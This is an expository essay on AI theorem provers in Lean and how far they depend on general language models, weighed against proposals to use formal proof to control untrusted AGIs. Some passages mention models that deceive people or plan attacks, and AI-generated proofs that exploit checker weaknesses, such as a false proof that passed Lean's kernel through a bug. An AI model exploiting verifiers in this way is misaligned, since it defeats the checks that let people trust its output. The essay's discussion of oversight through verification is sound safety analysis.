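# Formal theorem-proving AI and its dependence on general language models

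## Four ways a prover can depend on a general model

Formal theorem proving means writing mathematical proofs in a language so exact that a computer can check every step, using software called a proof assistant. For decades people wrote formal proofs by hand, which took a lot of work. According to an October 2026 Indian Express article on AI and mathematics, the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 work-years and around 500,000 lines. AI systems have reduced the work required. The same article reports that in September 2026 Anthropic said its model Claude had turned a known proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into 13 million lines of checkable code in 11 days.

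A prover is an AI system that writes formal proofs. Some provers, such as Claude, GPT and Gemini, are general models, meaning language models trained for a wide range of tasks. Others are specialised, meaning they are trained mainly to write formal proofs. Most specialised provers still depend on a general model in some way, and how much they depend on it determines whether formal proving could advance quickly while general AI does not improve.

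### One theorem in Lean

Most AI work on formal proof uses Lean, a proof assistant that is also a programming language. Leonardo de Moura created it at Microsoft Research in 2013, and since 2023 a nonprofit, the Lean Focused Research Organization (Lean FRO), has led its development. Here is a complete Lean proof that the sum of two even integers is even:

```lean
theorem even_sum (a b : ℤ) (ha : Even a) (hb : Even b) : Even (a + b) := by
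  obtain ⟨m, hm⟩ := ha
  obtain ⟨n, hn⟩ := hb
  use m + n
  omega
```

The first line is the statement. It introduces two integers `a` and `b`, the assumption `ha` that `a` is even, and the assumption `hb` that `b` is even. The conclusion comes after the last colon. `Even` comes from Mathlib, Lean's community mathematics library, which defines a number a to be even if a = r + r for some r of the same type, here an integer.

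Everything after `by` is the proof. Each line of it is a tactic, a command that changes the proof state, and the proof state lists what the prover may assume and what remains to be shown. Lean displays it beside the code, with the goal after the symbol ⊢, and the textbook chapter *Proofs with structure* teaches beginners to follow a proof by watching this display. Before the first tactic it reads:

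```
a b : ℤ
ha : Even a
hb : Even b
⊢ Even (a + b)
```

The tactic `obtain` unpacks an assumption. Since `a` is even, some integer m satisfies a = m + m, and the tactic adds m and that equation to the list. After the second `obtain` the state is:

```
a b m : ℤ
hm : a = m + m
n : ℤ
hn : b = n + n
⊢ Even (a + b)
```

The proof now needs a number that gives a + b when added to itself. The line `use m + n` supplies one, and the goal becomes a + b = m + n + (m + n). The tactic `omega`, which settles linear equations and inequalities over whole numbers by a fixed procedure, completes the remaining routine arithmetic.

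Only the step `use m + n` takes any thought. With `use m`, the goal would have become a + b = m + m, which does not follow from the assumptions, and `omega` would have failed. Lean's official tutorial, *Theorem Proving in Lean 4*, proves the same fact for natural numbers in the same way, by unpacking the two witnesses and offering their sum, but it spells out the arithmetic. Mathlib already contains a lemma that m + n is even exactly when m and n are both even or both odd, and a prover that finds it can finish at once. Much of the practical skill in Lean is knowing what the library contains.

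### What the kernel guarantees

Tactics are programs, some of them complex, and any of them may have bugs. Lean therefore requires each tactic to produce a proof term, an explicit derivation in Lean's underlying logic, which a small program called the kernel checks against the logical rules. According to Lean's reference manual, this means a bug in a tactic does not threaten the soundness of the system as a whole. *Type Checking in Lean 4* describes the kernel as the minimum machinery needed to construct expressions in Lean's logic and check them.

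This division of labour matters for AI because language models produce plausible but faulty arguments that a person reading a long proof may miss. The kernel rejects an invalid derivation regardless of its author, so a prover can make a thousand bad attempts at a theorem and waste only computing time.

When the kernel accepts a proof, the statement follows from the definitions, theorems and axioms that the file and its imports declare. An author can still cheat or make a mistake by using the placeholder `sorry` for a missing proof, which Lean records as an extra axiom, or by declaring other axioms. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* gives the command that lists every axiom behind a theorem, and names the three standard ones. It also groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with malicious code, since both may exploit weaknesses in the system, and recommends checking them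 with a tool named comparator. Comparator builds the proof in a sandbox, replays it through independent checkers, and confirms that the theorem matches a statement that someone wrote separately in a trusted file. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, notes that nobody has yet systematically run the needed tests on the Lean code that came with about 45% of the 722 mathematics papers OpenAI released in October 2026.

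The kernel can also have bugs. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a false, AI-assisted disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers, which got past the kernel by exploiting a missing check. Lean's developers pushed a fix one hour after they received a reduced example of the bug, according to de Moura's *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026). The false proof also got past an outdated version of an independent checker because of an unrelated bug. Lean has since added four more kernels to its distribution. One of them, con-leche, comes with a machine-checked proof of its consistency, which Claude wrote under close human supervision, according to de Moura's *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026). That proof assumes that the set theory behind it is consistent, and it does not cover the compiler. Still, these are ordinary software errors, and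 more work makes them less common.

A better kernel doesn't help when a formal statement says the wrong thing. If someone formalizing the theorem above typed `Even (a + a)` by mistake, the kernel would accept a proof of that statement, and the result would be true but useless. That mistake is easy to spot, but an error in a definition is harder to notice. If they had written their own version of `Even` and let r be any real number, every integer would count as even, because half of any integer is a real number. The theorem's first line would look the same. Faithfulness is whether a formal statement says what its author meant, and only someone who understands the intended meaning can judge it. As Rothgang points out in *Introduction to Mathlib* (2026), a reader with a certified proof would still need to review the definitions. A formal proof can also differ from the written one. Bastounis,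 Circelli and Hansen (2026) contend in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* that OpenAI's Lean proof about the equations of fluid flow does not correspond to the prose proof it accompanies.

### Mathlib, proof search and benchmarks

Because of Mathlib, most authors don't have to invent definitions at all. As of July 2026 it held 133,810 definitions and 281,979 theorems from 772 contributors, according to the official count cited in *Formalization of non-Archimedean functional analysis 1* (2026). Lean generates many of these entries automatically, but people curate the library. Rothgang puts the number of reviewers at 60, of whom 28 can accept contributions, and lists audited definitions among the library's purposes. A prover uses Mathlib as a vocabulary and a stock of lemmas, and developers also use it as training data. Although a few hundred thousand theorems make a large library, they are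 very little text compared with what general models train on.

Provers write proofs in two main ways. In step-by-step proving, the model receives the current proof state and proposes the next tactic, then Lean runs the tactic and returns the new state or an error. A search program tracks the branches, abandoning those that fail and extending those that look promising. In whole-proof generation, the model writes the entire proof at once, sometimes after long reasoning in ordinary language, and Lean checks it. If the proof fails, the model can start again or use the error messages to repair it. Both methods can find more proofs with more computation, so a prover's results depend heavily on its search budget, the amount of computation it may use on each problem.

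The literature often uses two benchmarks, miniF2F and PutnamBench. miniF2F is a set of 488 formal problem statements, mostly from school olympiads and from high-school and undergraduate mathematics. PutnamBench is much harder, with several hundred problems from the Putnam competition for undergraduates in the United States and Canada. Developers often report a score as pass@k, the share of problems that at least one of k attempts solves. A prover that solves 60% of problems with one attempt each is much stronger than one that needs up to 8,192 attempts per problem to reach 60%. People wrote the formal statements in both benchmarks, so the prover does not have to translate problems into formal language, as it would almost anywhere else.

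### The four dependences

A prover can depend on a general model for its starting weights, its training data, help while it works on a problem, and the statements it has to prove.

A prover depends most visibly on a general model for its starting weights. Developers usually take a base model, already trained on an enormous quantity of text and code, and continue its training on Lean. Goedel-Prover-V2, an open Lean prover from 2025, started from Qwen3, a family of general models by Alibaba. It began with whatever Qwen3 had learned about algebra, programming and ordinary argument. A prover without this dependence would start from random weights and learn only from formal material.

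A prover can gain general ability from a general model through its training data, even if the two share no weights. For DeepSeek-Prover-V2, also from 2025, the developers used DeepSeek-V3, the company's general model, to break hard theorems into chains of smaller lemmas. A smaller prover then proved the lemmas, and the developers combined the assembled proofs with DeepSeek-V3's reasoning to make training examples. The largest version of the prover also took its starting weights from DeepSeek-V3, so the two kinds of dependence often occur together. A new network trained only on such examples could truthfully be described as having no general pretraining, even though it learned how to approach theorems from a general model's output.

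Help at proof time covers anything a general model does while the prover is working, such as sketching a plan in plain language, picking lemmas from Mathlib, interpreting an error message, or deciding when to give up on an approach. Developers call a model that works in a loop with tools such as Lean an agent. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* describes a case from early 2026 in which a 23-year-old used ChatGPT and Lean to solve Erdős Problem 1196, which had been open for 60 years, in just over 80 minutes of computing time. The account mentions no specialised prover, so it shows complete dependence on a general model, which supplied the mathematics while Lean checked it.

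Unlike the earlier two routes, this one requires the general model to be available every time the prover attempts a proof, which matters for policy. If a general model supplied only its weights or some training data, the prover will run as before even if that model later becomes unavailable.

A prover can also depend on a general model for its formal statements, though this is the least noticed of the four dependencies. Mathematicians and engineers express what they want in ordinary language, which must be translated into Lean before a prover can begin. When software does the translation, it is called autoformalization, and today the software is usually a general model. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, for example, practised on formal problems that a version of Gemini had translated from ordinary mathematical English. These problems were also training data, but they belong here because Gemini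 supplied the questions and AlphaProof had to find the proofs itself. A person can quickly translate the few lines of a contest problem, but a long research proof requires many intermediate statements and definitions, any of which may be subtly wrong in a way that a proof checker's kernel cannot detect.

A prover may use a general model in one of these ways because it is convenient, even if it is not necessary. Human experts can write the statements instead, a longer search may make up for a missing plan, and a prover can generate training data from its own successful proofs because the kernel certifies each one. So for each dependence, it is useful to know what could replace the general model and what the trade-offs would be.

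### The question

How far could formal ability rise if general models stayed at a fixed, weak level?

Let F(G, s) be the best formal ability that anyone can reach with general models at level G and an amount s of money and computation spent on formal training and search. The question is whether F keeps rising as s grows while G stays low. If it does, formal proving can be developed on its own. If F soon flattens, further progress has to wait for better general models. It is hard to tell from recent years which is true because G and s have risen together. The best evidence comes from cases where only one of them changed, and there are few of those.

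"Fixed" here means that the models stop improving but remain available. Developers could still fine-tune them, generate data with them and use them for translation.

For a safety planner, a general model is "weak" if it lacks the abilities that make advanced AI dangerous, such as breaking into well-defended computer systems or conducting AI research without supervision. "Weak" could also be defined by date, such as the general models of early 2023, or by size, such as models below some number of parameters. Date and size are easy to measure, but they are poor proxies for dangerous abilities where a small recent model outperforms a large old one.

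How far a prover can go is better thought of as a series of levels. The lowest is contest mathematics, where AlphaProof reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2024, according to Lean FRO's *About* page. Next is formalising known research mathematics, such as Claude's work on Fermat's Last Theorem. Above that is proving new theorems. The highest claim so far came on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, found with Claude's help and written in roughly 17 million lines of Lean. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that the Lean FRO ran the code through Lean's checker and declared "full confidence" in it. Both the Fermat and Riemann work used Claude, a strong general model, so they leave open how far a prover could get without one.

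Software verification has its own scale of difficulty, from short functions to whole operating systems, and this is the scale a safety planner mostly cares about. Verified code comes with a machine-checked proof that it meets its specification, a formal statement of what the program must do or must never do. Metz, in *Cyber Defence*, reports that AI systems can now find and exploit software flaws very quickly, and that several startups, along with Anthropic and OpenAI, hope to respond by verifying the world's software in Lean. He adds that someone must first write down how the application should behave. Of the four dependences, this is the need for statements, and a prover that excels on miniF2F may not help with it.

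The planner's interest goes back to differential technological development, an idea the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed in 2002. He argued that society should speed up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones, since the order in which technologies arrive affects how dangerous they are. Provers look like good candidates because an independent program can check their proofs, so people can use the proofs without trusting the system that produced them. Strong provers could also harden software before more capable and less predictable AI arrives. But this plan requires formal proving ability (F) to rise while general ability (G) is still low. If a prover that can verify an operating system has to be built on a general model that can also attack one, the protection and the danger arrive together, and the planner gains no time.

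## The case for advancing formal proving ahead of general AI

The case for developing provers while general models are still weak draws on people who want strong provers for safety or security. The fullest statement comes from Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*. Max Tegmark is a physicist at MIT, and Steve Omohundro works at Beneficial AI Research. They call mathematical proof "humanity's most powerful tool for controlling AGIs", where an AGI is an AI system with general abilities at or above the human level. Vitalik Buterin, who created the blockchain Ethereum, and companies that verify software have argued for parts of the same view on security grounds. Put together, the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

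1. People can check a formal proof without trusting whoever, or whatever, wrote it.
2. A prover produces only proofs, so it can do less harm than a system that gives advice or takes actions.
3. Verified software and hardware help defenders more than attackers.
4. A prover can improve by practising against the kernel, without a more capable general model behind it.
5. Therefore funders and governments should pay for provers first.

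Tegmark and Omohundro want strong provers soon, but they expect language models to supply much of the improvement. They don't claim that provers can advance without better general models.

### Checking a proof without trusting its author

Tegmark and Omohundro would let people use AI systems that nobody understands if each system supplies a safety proof for the actions it recommends. People could validate the proofs "independent of the alignment status of the AGIs which generated them", meaning whether or not the AIs' aims match what people want. The scheme works because finding a proof can be very hard while checking one is easy. Their example is Metamath, an older proof assistant, whose checker is 300 lines of Python and runs in time proportional to the length of the proof.

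This is the strongest part of the case, although the checker itself can have bugs, as the false Collatz disproof showed. The usual remedy is to run several independently written checkers, since the same flaw is unlikely to appear in all of them. Lean FRO (2026) lists three alternatives to Lean's reference kernel, two written in Rust and one in Lean, and hosts a public site where anyone can submit another. This protection depends on keeping all the checkers up to date.

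Someone still has to judge whether the theorem is the right one. In *Asking the Right Question*, Brando Miranda (2026) writes, "Let the verifier check the answer; let the human check the question." Miranda thinks deciding what to ask may be the part people cannot hand over.

### How narrow a prover is

According to Tegmark and Omohundro, language models could already write code, design molecules, plan attacks and deceive people in 2023. An engineer who asks a general model for advice is exposed to all of those abilities. A prover's answer goes to a proof-checking kernel, which accepts or rejects it, so nobody has to read the answer or be persuaded by it. Tegmark and Omohundro would let AI write the code and the proof, but never the proof-checker.

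However, a prover that outputs only formal proofs may still have broader abilities. If developers train it from the weights of a strong general model, anyone who holds the prover's weights may be able to use them for other work. Researchers can measure how much of the general model's ability remains after this training.

Some mathematical results are also dangerous in themselves. DARPA's *Exponentiating Mathematics (expMath)* (2025), a call for proposals in a US defence research programme on AI and mathematics, lists faster algorithms for factoring semiprimes (products of two primes) among hard problems that matter to national security. Much of today's encryption is safe only because factoring such numbers takes too long. A prover that helped someone find a fast method would help attackers, even if a kernel had checked the result.

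Verified code can have more effects than a proof, because the code runs. The kernel rules out only behaviour that the specification forbids, so an untrusted author can make the code do anything else.

### Why verification might favour defence

Buterin described defensive acceleration, or d/acc, in his late-2023 essay "My techno-optimism", which he discussed with the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours. d/acc is closely related to differential technological development but also favours technologies that do not concentrate power. When Buterin (2024) presented it at an Ethereum conference in *The d/acc Vision*, the organisers listed decentralisation, democracy and defensive technology among its values, with computer security and defence against biological threats as examples.

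Buterin (2026), in *Vitalik*, applies this preference for defence to formal verification. He wants an internet where building a secure system costs less than breaking one, and he rejects the view that security now means outspending the attacker on AI. He expects AI bug-finding to cause severe trouble for a while and then leave defenders better off than before. He argues that verification helps most when the goal is much simpler than the program. For example, the software behind a STARK, a cryptographic certificate that a computation was done correctly, is very complicated, but its main property takes one sentence. If the certificate links program P, input x and output y, then either P(x) = y or someone has broken the underlying hash function. A user who trusts the proof can read that sentence instead of the code.

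The same essay gives good reasons for caution. In 2011 researchers found that CompCert, a C compiler with a formal proof of correctness, could generate faulty code for programs that needed a lot of stack memory. Its model of the processor left out a size limit, on the assumption that another tool would catch the problem. In November 2025 Filippo Valsorda reported that a partly verified cryptography library produced different keys and signatures from the same input on different machines. Its developers had not finished the proofs for the code that ran on certain ARM processors. Buterin traces failures like these either to code that nobody verified or to properties that nobody thought to state. He also imagines ten Ethereum implementations, all provably equivalent and all with the same fatal flaw, though he considers this much less likely than a flaw in one of today's implementations.

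Galois, a formal methods company, makes the case more urgently in *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This*. In one month of 2026, Mozilla used Claude Mythos and other models to fix 423 security bugs in Firefox, more than in the previous 15 months combined. Galois finds this alarming because attackers can use the same models and need only one bug, while defenders must find them all. A proof can rule out a whole class of bugs at once. Galois therefore proposes building benchmarks for AI-written proofs, using AI to improve and connect existing verification tools, and then securing critical systems, including AI infrastructure.

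Buterin quotes Mozilla's view that defenders can now win decisively, and points out that Mozilla's post never mentions formal verification. If general models can find nearly all the bugs in a program, defenders may do well without proofs, which would weaken the argument for funding provers first.

Neither Galois nor Buterin asks for provers that are independent of general models. Galois bases its optimism on how good modern models have become at mathematics, and compares AI to a poison that also yields the antidote. The computer scientist Martin Kleppmann, whose prediction Willison (2025) reports, expects language models to bring verification into the mainstream because they make the tools easier to use and write code that needs checking. The Lean FRO's own showcase also features a general-purpose AI, which converted zlib, a widely used compression library, from C to Lean and proved that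 decompressing a compressed file returns the original, provided the output limit is large enough. The theorem covers files that the library compressed itself, but not how the program handles a corrupted file from an attacker.

### Practice against the kernel

Whether provers can advance separately from general AI depends mostly on how they learn. Tegmark and Omohundro treat proving as a search problem. A proof is a string of symbols, so the number of candidates grows exponentially with length, but a computer can quickly check whether one is correct. They compare this with Go and chess, where DeepMind's AlphaZero became stronger than any person by playing against itself. In Lean, the kernel would take the place of the game's rules. It can check any number of attempts, so a prover would need neither a human judge nor a more capable model to learn from.

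Tegmark and Omohundro also explain why dividing the problem helps so much. If a proof is 2n binary symbols long, blind search may have to try 2²ⁿ strings, but splitting the theorem into two lemmas with proofs of length n reduces the search to 2ⁿ + 2ⁿ. For a 40-symbol proof, that means about two million candidates instead of about a trillion. The saving depends on choosing a good intermediate lemma. They expect language models to break proofs into natural subgoals as a person would, whereas a specialised prover would have to learn that skill through practice.

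The evidence for progress in formal proving is encouraging but limited. In 2020 OpenAI's GPT-f proved 56.5% of Metamath theorems, and in 2022 Meta's HyperTree Proof Search reached 82.6%. Those theorems came from a library in which people had already chosen the definitions, stated the results and found proofs. A prover working on new software or new mathematics doesn't start with such a library.

A chess program can also practice against itself, because each game starts from the same position and its opponent improves as it does. A prover needs a steady supply of statements that are neither trivial nor impossibly hard. Tegmark and Omohundro expect automatic translation and synthetic examples to produce enough of them, and today general models do most of that translation.

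### Provably Safe Systems, step by step

Tegmark and Omohundro want powerful computers to run only programs that come with proofs of safety. They call these programs proof-carrying code, after an idea in George Necula's 1998 thesis. To make one, somebody has to find the algorithm, write the specification and the code, and prove that the code meets the specification.

Tegmark and Omohundro's plan uses untrusted AI for most of this work. Developers first train a neural network to do something useful, and it learns an algorithm that nobody can read. People then write down the properties the finished program must have, with AI helping them to notice gaps. Next, either a language model writes the program directly, or a second AI examines the trained network and converts the learned algorithm into ordinary code. This conversion relies on mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's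 internal parts produce its behaviour. Finally, an AI searches for a proof, and a small checker accepts or rejects it. Only the checker needs to be sound, so the AI that searches for proofs can be untrustworthy, although the blog Bayesian Investor's summary of the plan starts from trustworthy ones.

The plan relies on hardware for enforcement. A graphics processor would run only code that has a valid proof, and secure chips in drones or laboratory machines would check a formal rule before each action. Tegmark and Omohundro apply this to a terrorist group that uses AI to make and spread a virus. Without safety proofs, design software would not provide the virus's genome, DNA synthesis machines would not print it and drones would not fly. An attacker would have to defeat all of these controls, but people would first have to install them nearly everywhere.

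Tegmark and Omohundro suggest starting with easier goals, such as proving that nobody can enter a computer without valid credentials, which they call "quite easy" to specify. That is optimistic. Buterin, who has watched engineers try to write such specifications for real cryptographic code, warns that the statement to prove is sometimes no simpler than the program. Tegmark and Omohundro are more cautious about producing the code and proofs. They cite seL4, a small verified operating-system kernel that took people enormous effort, and say that AI must learn to build such systems quickly and at scale.

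For anyone who wants provers ahead of general AI, the weakest point in the plan is converting a network's knowledge into code. Tegmark and Omohundro concede that an AI may need human-level general intelligence to do this for itself, in which case the safety method would be ready only after the system it was meant to control. They hope instead to use a separate AI that inspects the network from outside, but in 2023 mechanistic interpretability was a small field and most of its work was still done by hand. Bayesian Investor adds that developers must run a network to train it, before anyone can prove it safe, which conflicts with a rule that powerful hardware runs only proven programs.

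Tegmark and Omohundro also claim that proof is the only path to controllable AGI. Their argument starts from Gödel's completeness theorem, which guarantees that any statement true in every model of a set of axioms has a proof from those axioms. Real computers have finitely many states, so if a safety property has no proof, some sequence of events must violate it, and a capable adversary may find that sequence. The logic is sound, but it doesn't provide a usable proof. A safe program might have only proofs that are far too long to find, so a failed search wouldn't show whether the program is dangerous. The blog Bayesian Investor raises this problem and adds that people will probably ask for properties that don't quite match what they need. It still gives the strategy about a 50% chance of significantly reducing AI risk if the world coordinated to require it.

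### Who pays for formal mathematics

Funders already spend tens of millions of dollars on formal mathematics, mostly for the sake of mathematics. The Mathlib Initiative, which hires professional reviewers for Lean's library, began with $5 million from Alex Gerko, founder of the trading firm XTX Markets. He gave another $5 million to the Lean FRO, which had earlier received $5 million from Simons Foundation International, according to the Simons Foundation. The initiative launched in September 2025. The goals in its *Roadmap* for the year to September 2026 included answering 90% of review rounds within a week and preparing training data for AI. In July 2026, the Lean FRO announced the largest single donation in its history, from Amazon's automated reasoning group.

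The AI for Math Fund started in December 2024 with $9.2 million from XTX Markets and the goal of building a digital assistant for mathematicians (Bloomberg Law, *Billionaire Gerko’s XTX Markets Pours Millions Into AI for Math*, 2024). It has since grown to $31.5 million. Renaissance Philanthropy (2025), which runs the fund with XTX, announced the latest $13.5 million in a release dated March 2025, but the release must come from 2026 because it looks back on the 2025 grants. The first round paid for 29 projects, and applications for the second, with grants of $100,000 to $1 million each, closed on 30 March 2026. The fund looks for work that would probably not happen otherwise, and a safety funder would want to know the same about any grant for provers.

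DARPA's expMath programme aims to build an AI co-author for mathematicians. It runs for 36 months, with a planned start of 1 January 2026. By the end, its systems should correctly predict and prove missing lemmas in 90% of test problems, and solve problems 100 times faster than a graduate student working by hand. More than 130 people attended the opening event, according to DARPA's *expMath* page. DARPA has not published a total budget, but HigherGov, a site that tracks US government contracts, lists a three-year award of up to $5,046,736 made to the University of California, Los Angeles, in March 2026.

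DARPA comes closer than the other two funders to backing an alternative to larger general models. In its call for proposals, it criticises the technology industry for neglecting abstraction, the invention of general and reusable lemmas, in favour of purely statistical methods. Yet it also accepts proposals built on language models that call other software. Its test areas include the Navier–Stokes equations and the Riemann Hypothesis. Before the programme's first year was over, OpenAI and Anthropic had announced formal results in both areas using their own models, though critics dispute whether OpenAI's formal and written proofs match.

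Neither the Mathlib Initiative nor the AI for Math Fund cites protection from dangerous AI as a reason for its grants. DARPA includes "safer" AI algorithms and theoretical models of cybersecurity in its list of hard problems, but when applicants asked about uses in software and other fields, DARPA (2025) answered that the programme "focuses on pure math". Safety is the stated purpose of Galois's proposal, the Guaranteed Safe AI research agenda and the British agency ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme. A planner therefore shouldn't count the mathematics funding as spending on verified software, even if some of the tools are useful for both.

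### Which premises concern general models

People can check a proof without trusting its author, whether a general model, a specialised prover or a person wrote it. This depends on logic and the quality of the checker.

The case for advancing formal proving separately rests mainly on the claim that a prover can improve by practice. This is an empirical claim about how much provers depend on general models. If it is true, more training and search will keep improving a prover while the general model behind it stays fixed.

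Developers can make a prover narrow partly by design, since a kernel can discard every output except valid proofs. Whether the prover's abilities are also narrow is an empirical question that depends on whether developers can build a strong prover without starting from a strong general model.

Verification may favour defenders whenever it arrives, but the planner needs it to arrive before general models can carry out dangerous attacks. That timing depends on how much provers rely on those models for specifications, code and proofs.

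## The case that provers depend on general models

Opponents of separate development dispute that a prover can keep improving by practice without a better general model. Some hold that finding proofs itself takes general ability, so F(G, s) soon flattens as s grows if G stays fixed. Others grant that a narrow system may learn to prove whatever statement it receives, but think a general model will still be needed to choose, translate and specify the statements.

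### Where the ideas come from

The Lean proof about even numbers had one step that took thought, supplying m + n. Harder proofs have many such steps. On the strong view, a model learns to find these steps through broad training, because it sees more useful constructions in textbooks, research papers and code than it would in a formal library alone.

Suppose a proof needs three ideas, and a model has a 1 in 100 chance of guessing each one. If Lean can check only the finished proof, the model will need about a million attempts (100³). A model with a 1 in 10 chance for each idea will need about a thousand. Being ten times better at guessing each idea therefore helps as much as making a thousand times as many attempts, and the advantage grows with every further idea.

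Splitting the proof into lemmas would eliminate most of the weaker model's search, as Tegmark and Omohundro's arithmetic showed, but the prover has to choose the lemmas. The kernel can confirm that a lemma is true, but not whether it helps prove the theorem.

### The bitter lesson

The historical argument for the strong view comes from the computer scientist Rich Sutton. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) reviewed 70 years of AI research and concluded that general methods that exploit computation work best in the end, by a large margin, because computation keeps getting cheaper. He describes how researchers have repeatedly built their own knowledge of a field into programs, which helped at once. Progress then levelled off, and the breakthrough came from people who scaled up search and learning instead. In 1997 a chess program used massive search to beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov,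 to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of the game. The same pattern occurred in Go 20 years later, with learning by self-play as an important addition.

The clearest recent application to theorem proving is *h1* (Moalla, Rammal and colleagues, 2026), by a group that worked at Meta. It locates the human knowledge in workflows, which are programs that control when a model plans, how it splits a theorem into lemmas and which helper model it calls. Lean suits such workflows because it can check intermediate steps. The group put general models in a plain loop that returns Lean's feedback and keeps the model working, and the loop matched or beat most of the workflows at similar cost. Where a workflow still did better, using a newer general model in the same loop usually removed its advantage. Moalla and colleagues expect newer models to absorb the strategies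 that workflows now prescribe.

This supports the strong view less than it seems to. In most of these comparisons both systems ran on a general model, often the same one, so the results concern hand-built procedures, not whether a prover could work without a general model. An inexpensive open general model did outscore Leanstral 1.5, a model trained for Lean, on advanced algebra problems, but the comparison used the score that Leanstral's developers had published, so the two systems may have had different budgets. Moalla and colleagues also acknowledge that they can't measure the extent to which benchmark problems appeared in the general models' training data.

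Sutton's examples also fit the opposite view, because the chess and Go programs were narrow systems produced by general methods. A prover that learned only by search against the kernel would follow his advice at least as closely as a language model does. Sutton wants AI that can "discover like we can, not which contain what we have discovered", and a model trained on much of what people have written contains many of their discoveries.

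The bitter lesson therefore implies dependence on general models only if training on broad text is the cheapest way to turn computation into proofs. It may be the cheapest because a general model has many paying uses, so companies can justify spending far more on it than anyone spends on a prover. If that is the whole explanation, a large enough budget for provers would end the dependence, but it would not if broad text teaches ideas that no amount of formal practice would.

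### Szegedy's argument from language

Christian Szegedy, then at Google Research, developed a different argument, which starts from what a prover should work on. In *A Promising Path Towards Autoformalization and General Artificial Intelligence* (2020), he proposed building an AI for autoformalization, ideally one that learns with very little human help. An earlier draft, Szegedy (2019), concedes that leaving out natural language would make a prover much simpler to build. He gives three reasons for not doing so:

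- A purely formal prover needs a wide range of formal statements for training and testing, and people have formalised only a tiny part of mathematics.
- People could communicate with it only in formal code. If it invented its own definitions, its work would be alien mathematics that nobody could easily decipher.
- Experts would have to formalise every new field by hand before the prover could work on it.

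Szegedy argues that a prover exploring mathematics by itself, as AlphaZero explored its games, can go on deriving true but worthless statements forever, because it has no opponent to keep its learning on skills that matter. Somebody would have to define which statements are interesting, and nobody knows how. In the slides for his conference talk, *A Promising Path To Autoformalization and General AI* (2020), he rules out self-play in mathematics until someone solves this problem. He told the Hungarian news site Qubit (*Tíz éven belül jön a mesterséges matematikus*, 2021) that the safest course is to have the machine learn what people find interesting. That means reading their papers, which are full of logical leaps that even trained mathematicians struggle to follow.

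His own group's results show how much a prover can learn from practice once it has statements to prove. According to the 2020 slides, a prover that learned without human proofs proved 56% of the theorems in a library for HOL Light, an older proof assistant, while one that imitated human proofs proved 50%. But people had written that library, as they had GPT-f's Metamath theorems.

Szegedy also thought it would be easier to train one system to both reason and translate than to train one for either task alone. Better reasoning would let the system fill larger gaps in informal arguments, and better translation would give it more statements to practise on.

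He did not expect plain translation to work. A paper's terms often depend on definitions in some textbook, the same word can shift its meaning between pages, and some passages are simply wrong. Worse, a system that trained on its own mistranslations would produce more of them. So the 2019 draft proposes an indirect route with three parts:

1. One neural network turns each formal statement s into a list of numbers e(s), and learns to give statements with similar meanings similar lists.
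2. Another network looks at an image of a printed page p and predicts a(p), the list that a correct formal version of the page would have.
3. A search program starts from proved theorems, derives new ones by valid rules, and earns a reward for bringing e(s) close to a(p).

When the search finds a nontrivial statement that matches a page, the pair becomes a new training example for the page reader. The search derives only true statements, which keeps out false mistranslations, but the faithfulness problem remains because a true statement can still mean something different from the page. Szegedy called the filter against such candidates one of the most critical and weakest points of his proposal.

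He expected success to lead to general reasoning because he regards mathematics as reasoning about anything that can be stated precisely, including programs, chips and physical models. A system that could learn any branch of mathematics from its texts could then learn other sciences once they had been formalised. It could also turn a plain description of a program into a specification, code and a proof of correctness. He predicted a human-level mathematical reasoner within a decade.

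The step from mathematics to everything else is the weakest part of the argument, because much reasoning concerns matters that nobody has made precise. The target is also vague, and Silicon Reckoner's *What is "human-level mathematical reasoning"?* responds to his prediction by asking which humans he had in mind.

Later work supported Szegedy's premise, that formalisation takes a strong grasp of language, better than it supported his design. *Autoformalization with Large Language Models* (2022), by Wu, Jiang and colleagues including Szegedy, found that large language models could translate 25.3% of a set of competition problems perfectly without his page reader or guided search. He had expected formalisation to produce general ability, but general models came first and made formalisation practical, which is the less welcome order for a planner who wants provers early.

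Szegedy has since left Google and now works at Math Inc, a company that builds AI for formal mathematics. Audible's *Inside xAI, and the Bet on AI Math* reports that he now calls for Lean to serve as a checkable layer beneath all AI reasoning. TWIML AI's *Autoformalization and Verifiable Superintelligence with Christian Szegedy* says he sees formalisation as both a path to AI safety and a source of verified data for training models that surpass human scientists. He shares much of Tegmark and Omohundro's hope for safety through proof, and expects the same work to make AI more capable.

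### Proving separated from stating

Szegedy's reasons for involving language mostly concern how to obtain and choose statements. They support the weaker claim more than the claim that finding proofs needs general ability, and several recent works come close to the weaker claim.

*Towards a Common Framework for Autoformalization* (2025), which surveys 81 papers, describes translation as a task that large language models "naturally excel at". It suggests that language models could translate problems and leave the reasoning to formal tools, as an alternative or a complement to building general models that reason for themselves. A planner who accepted that division of labour would need a language model that is good at reading, but it might not have to be good at much else.

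In *Position*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Min, He and colleagues criticize most work on autoformalization for handling statements one at a time. They want systems to formalize complete theories, with axioms, definitions, theorems, proofs and the links between them. A system that does this has to choose definitions that will serve hundreds of later results, which is closer to doing mathematics than to translating a sentence.

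People could write the formal statements instead. In the slides of a February 2026 talk from the Topos Institute (2026), a speaker who presents DARPA's expMath as his own programme praises the progress of 2025 but notes that people still checked and corrected the translations. One of his examples is the 2023 proof of Marton's conjecture by Gowers, Green, Manners and Tao. He praises the collaboration that formalised it but calls the cost of doing the same across the mathematical literature prohibitive. This dependence on human labour becomes a dependence on general models only for someone who wants formalisation on a scale that people can't manage. A safety planner with a short list of critical programs may not need that scale.

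### Where the two views part

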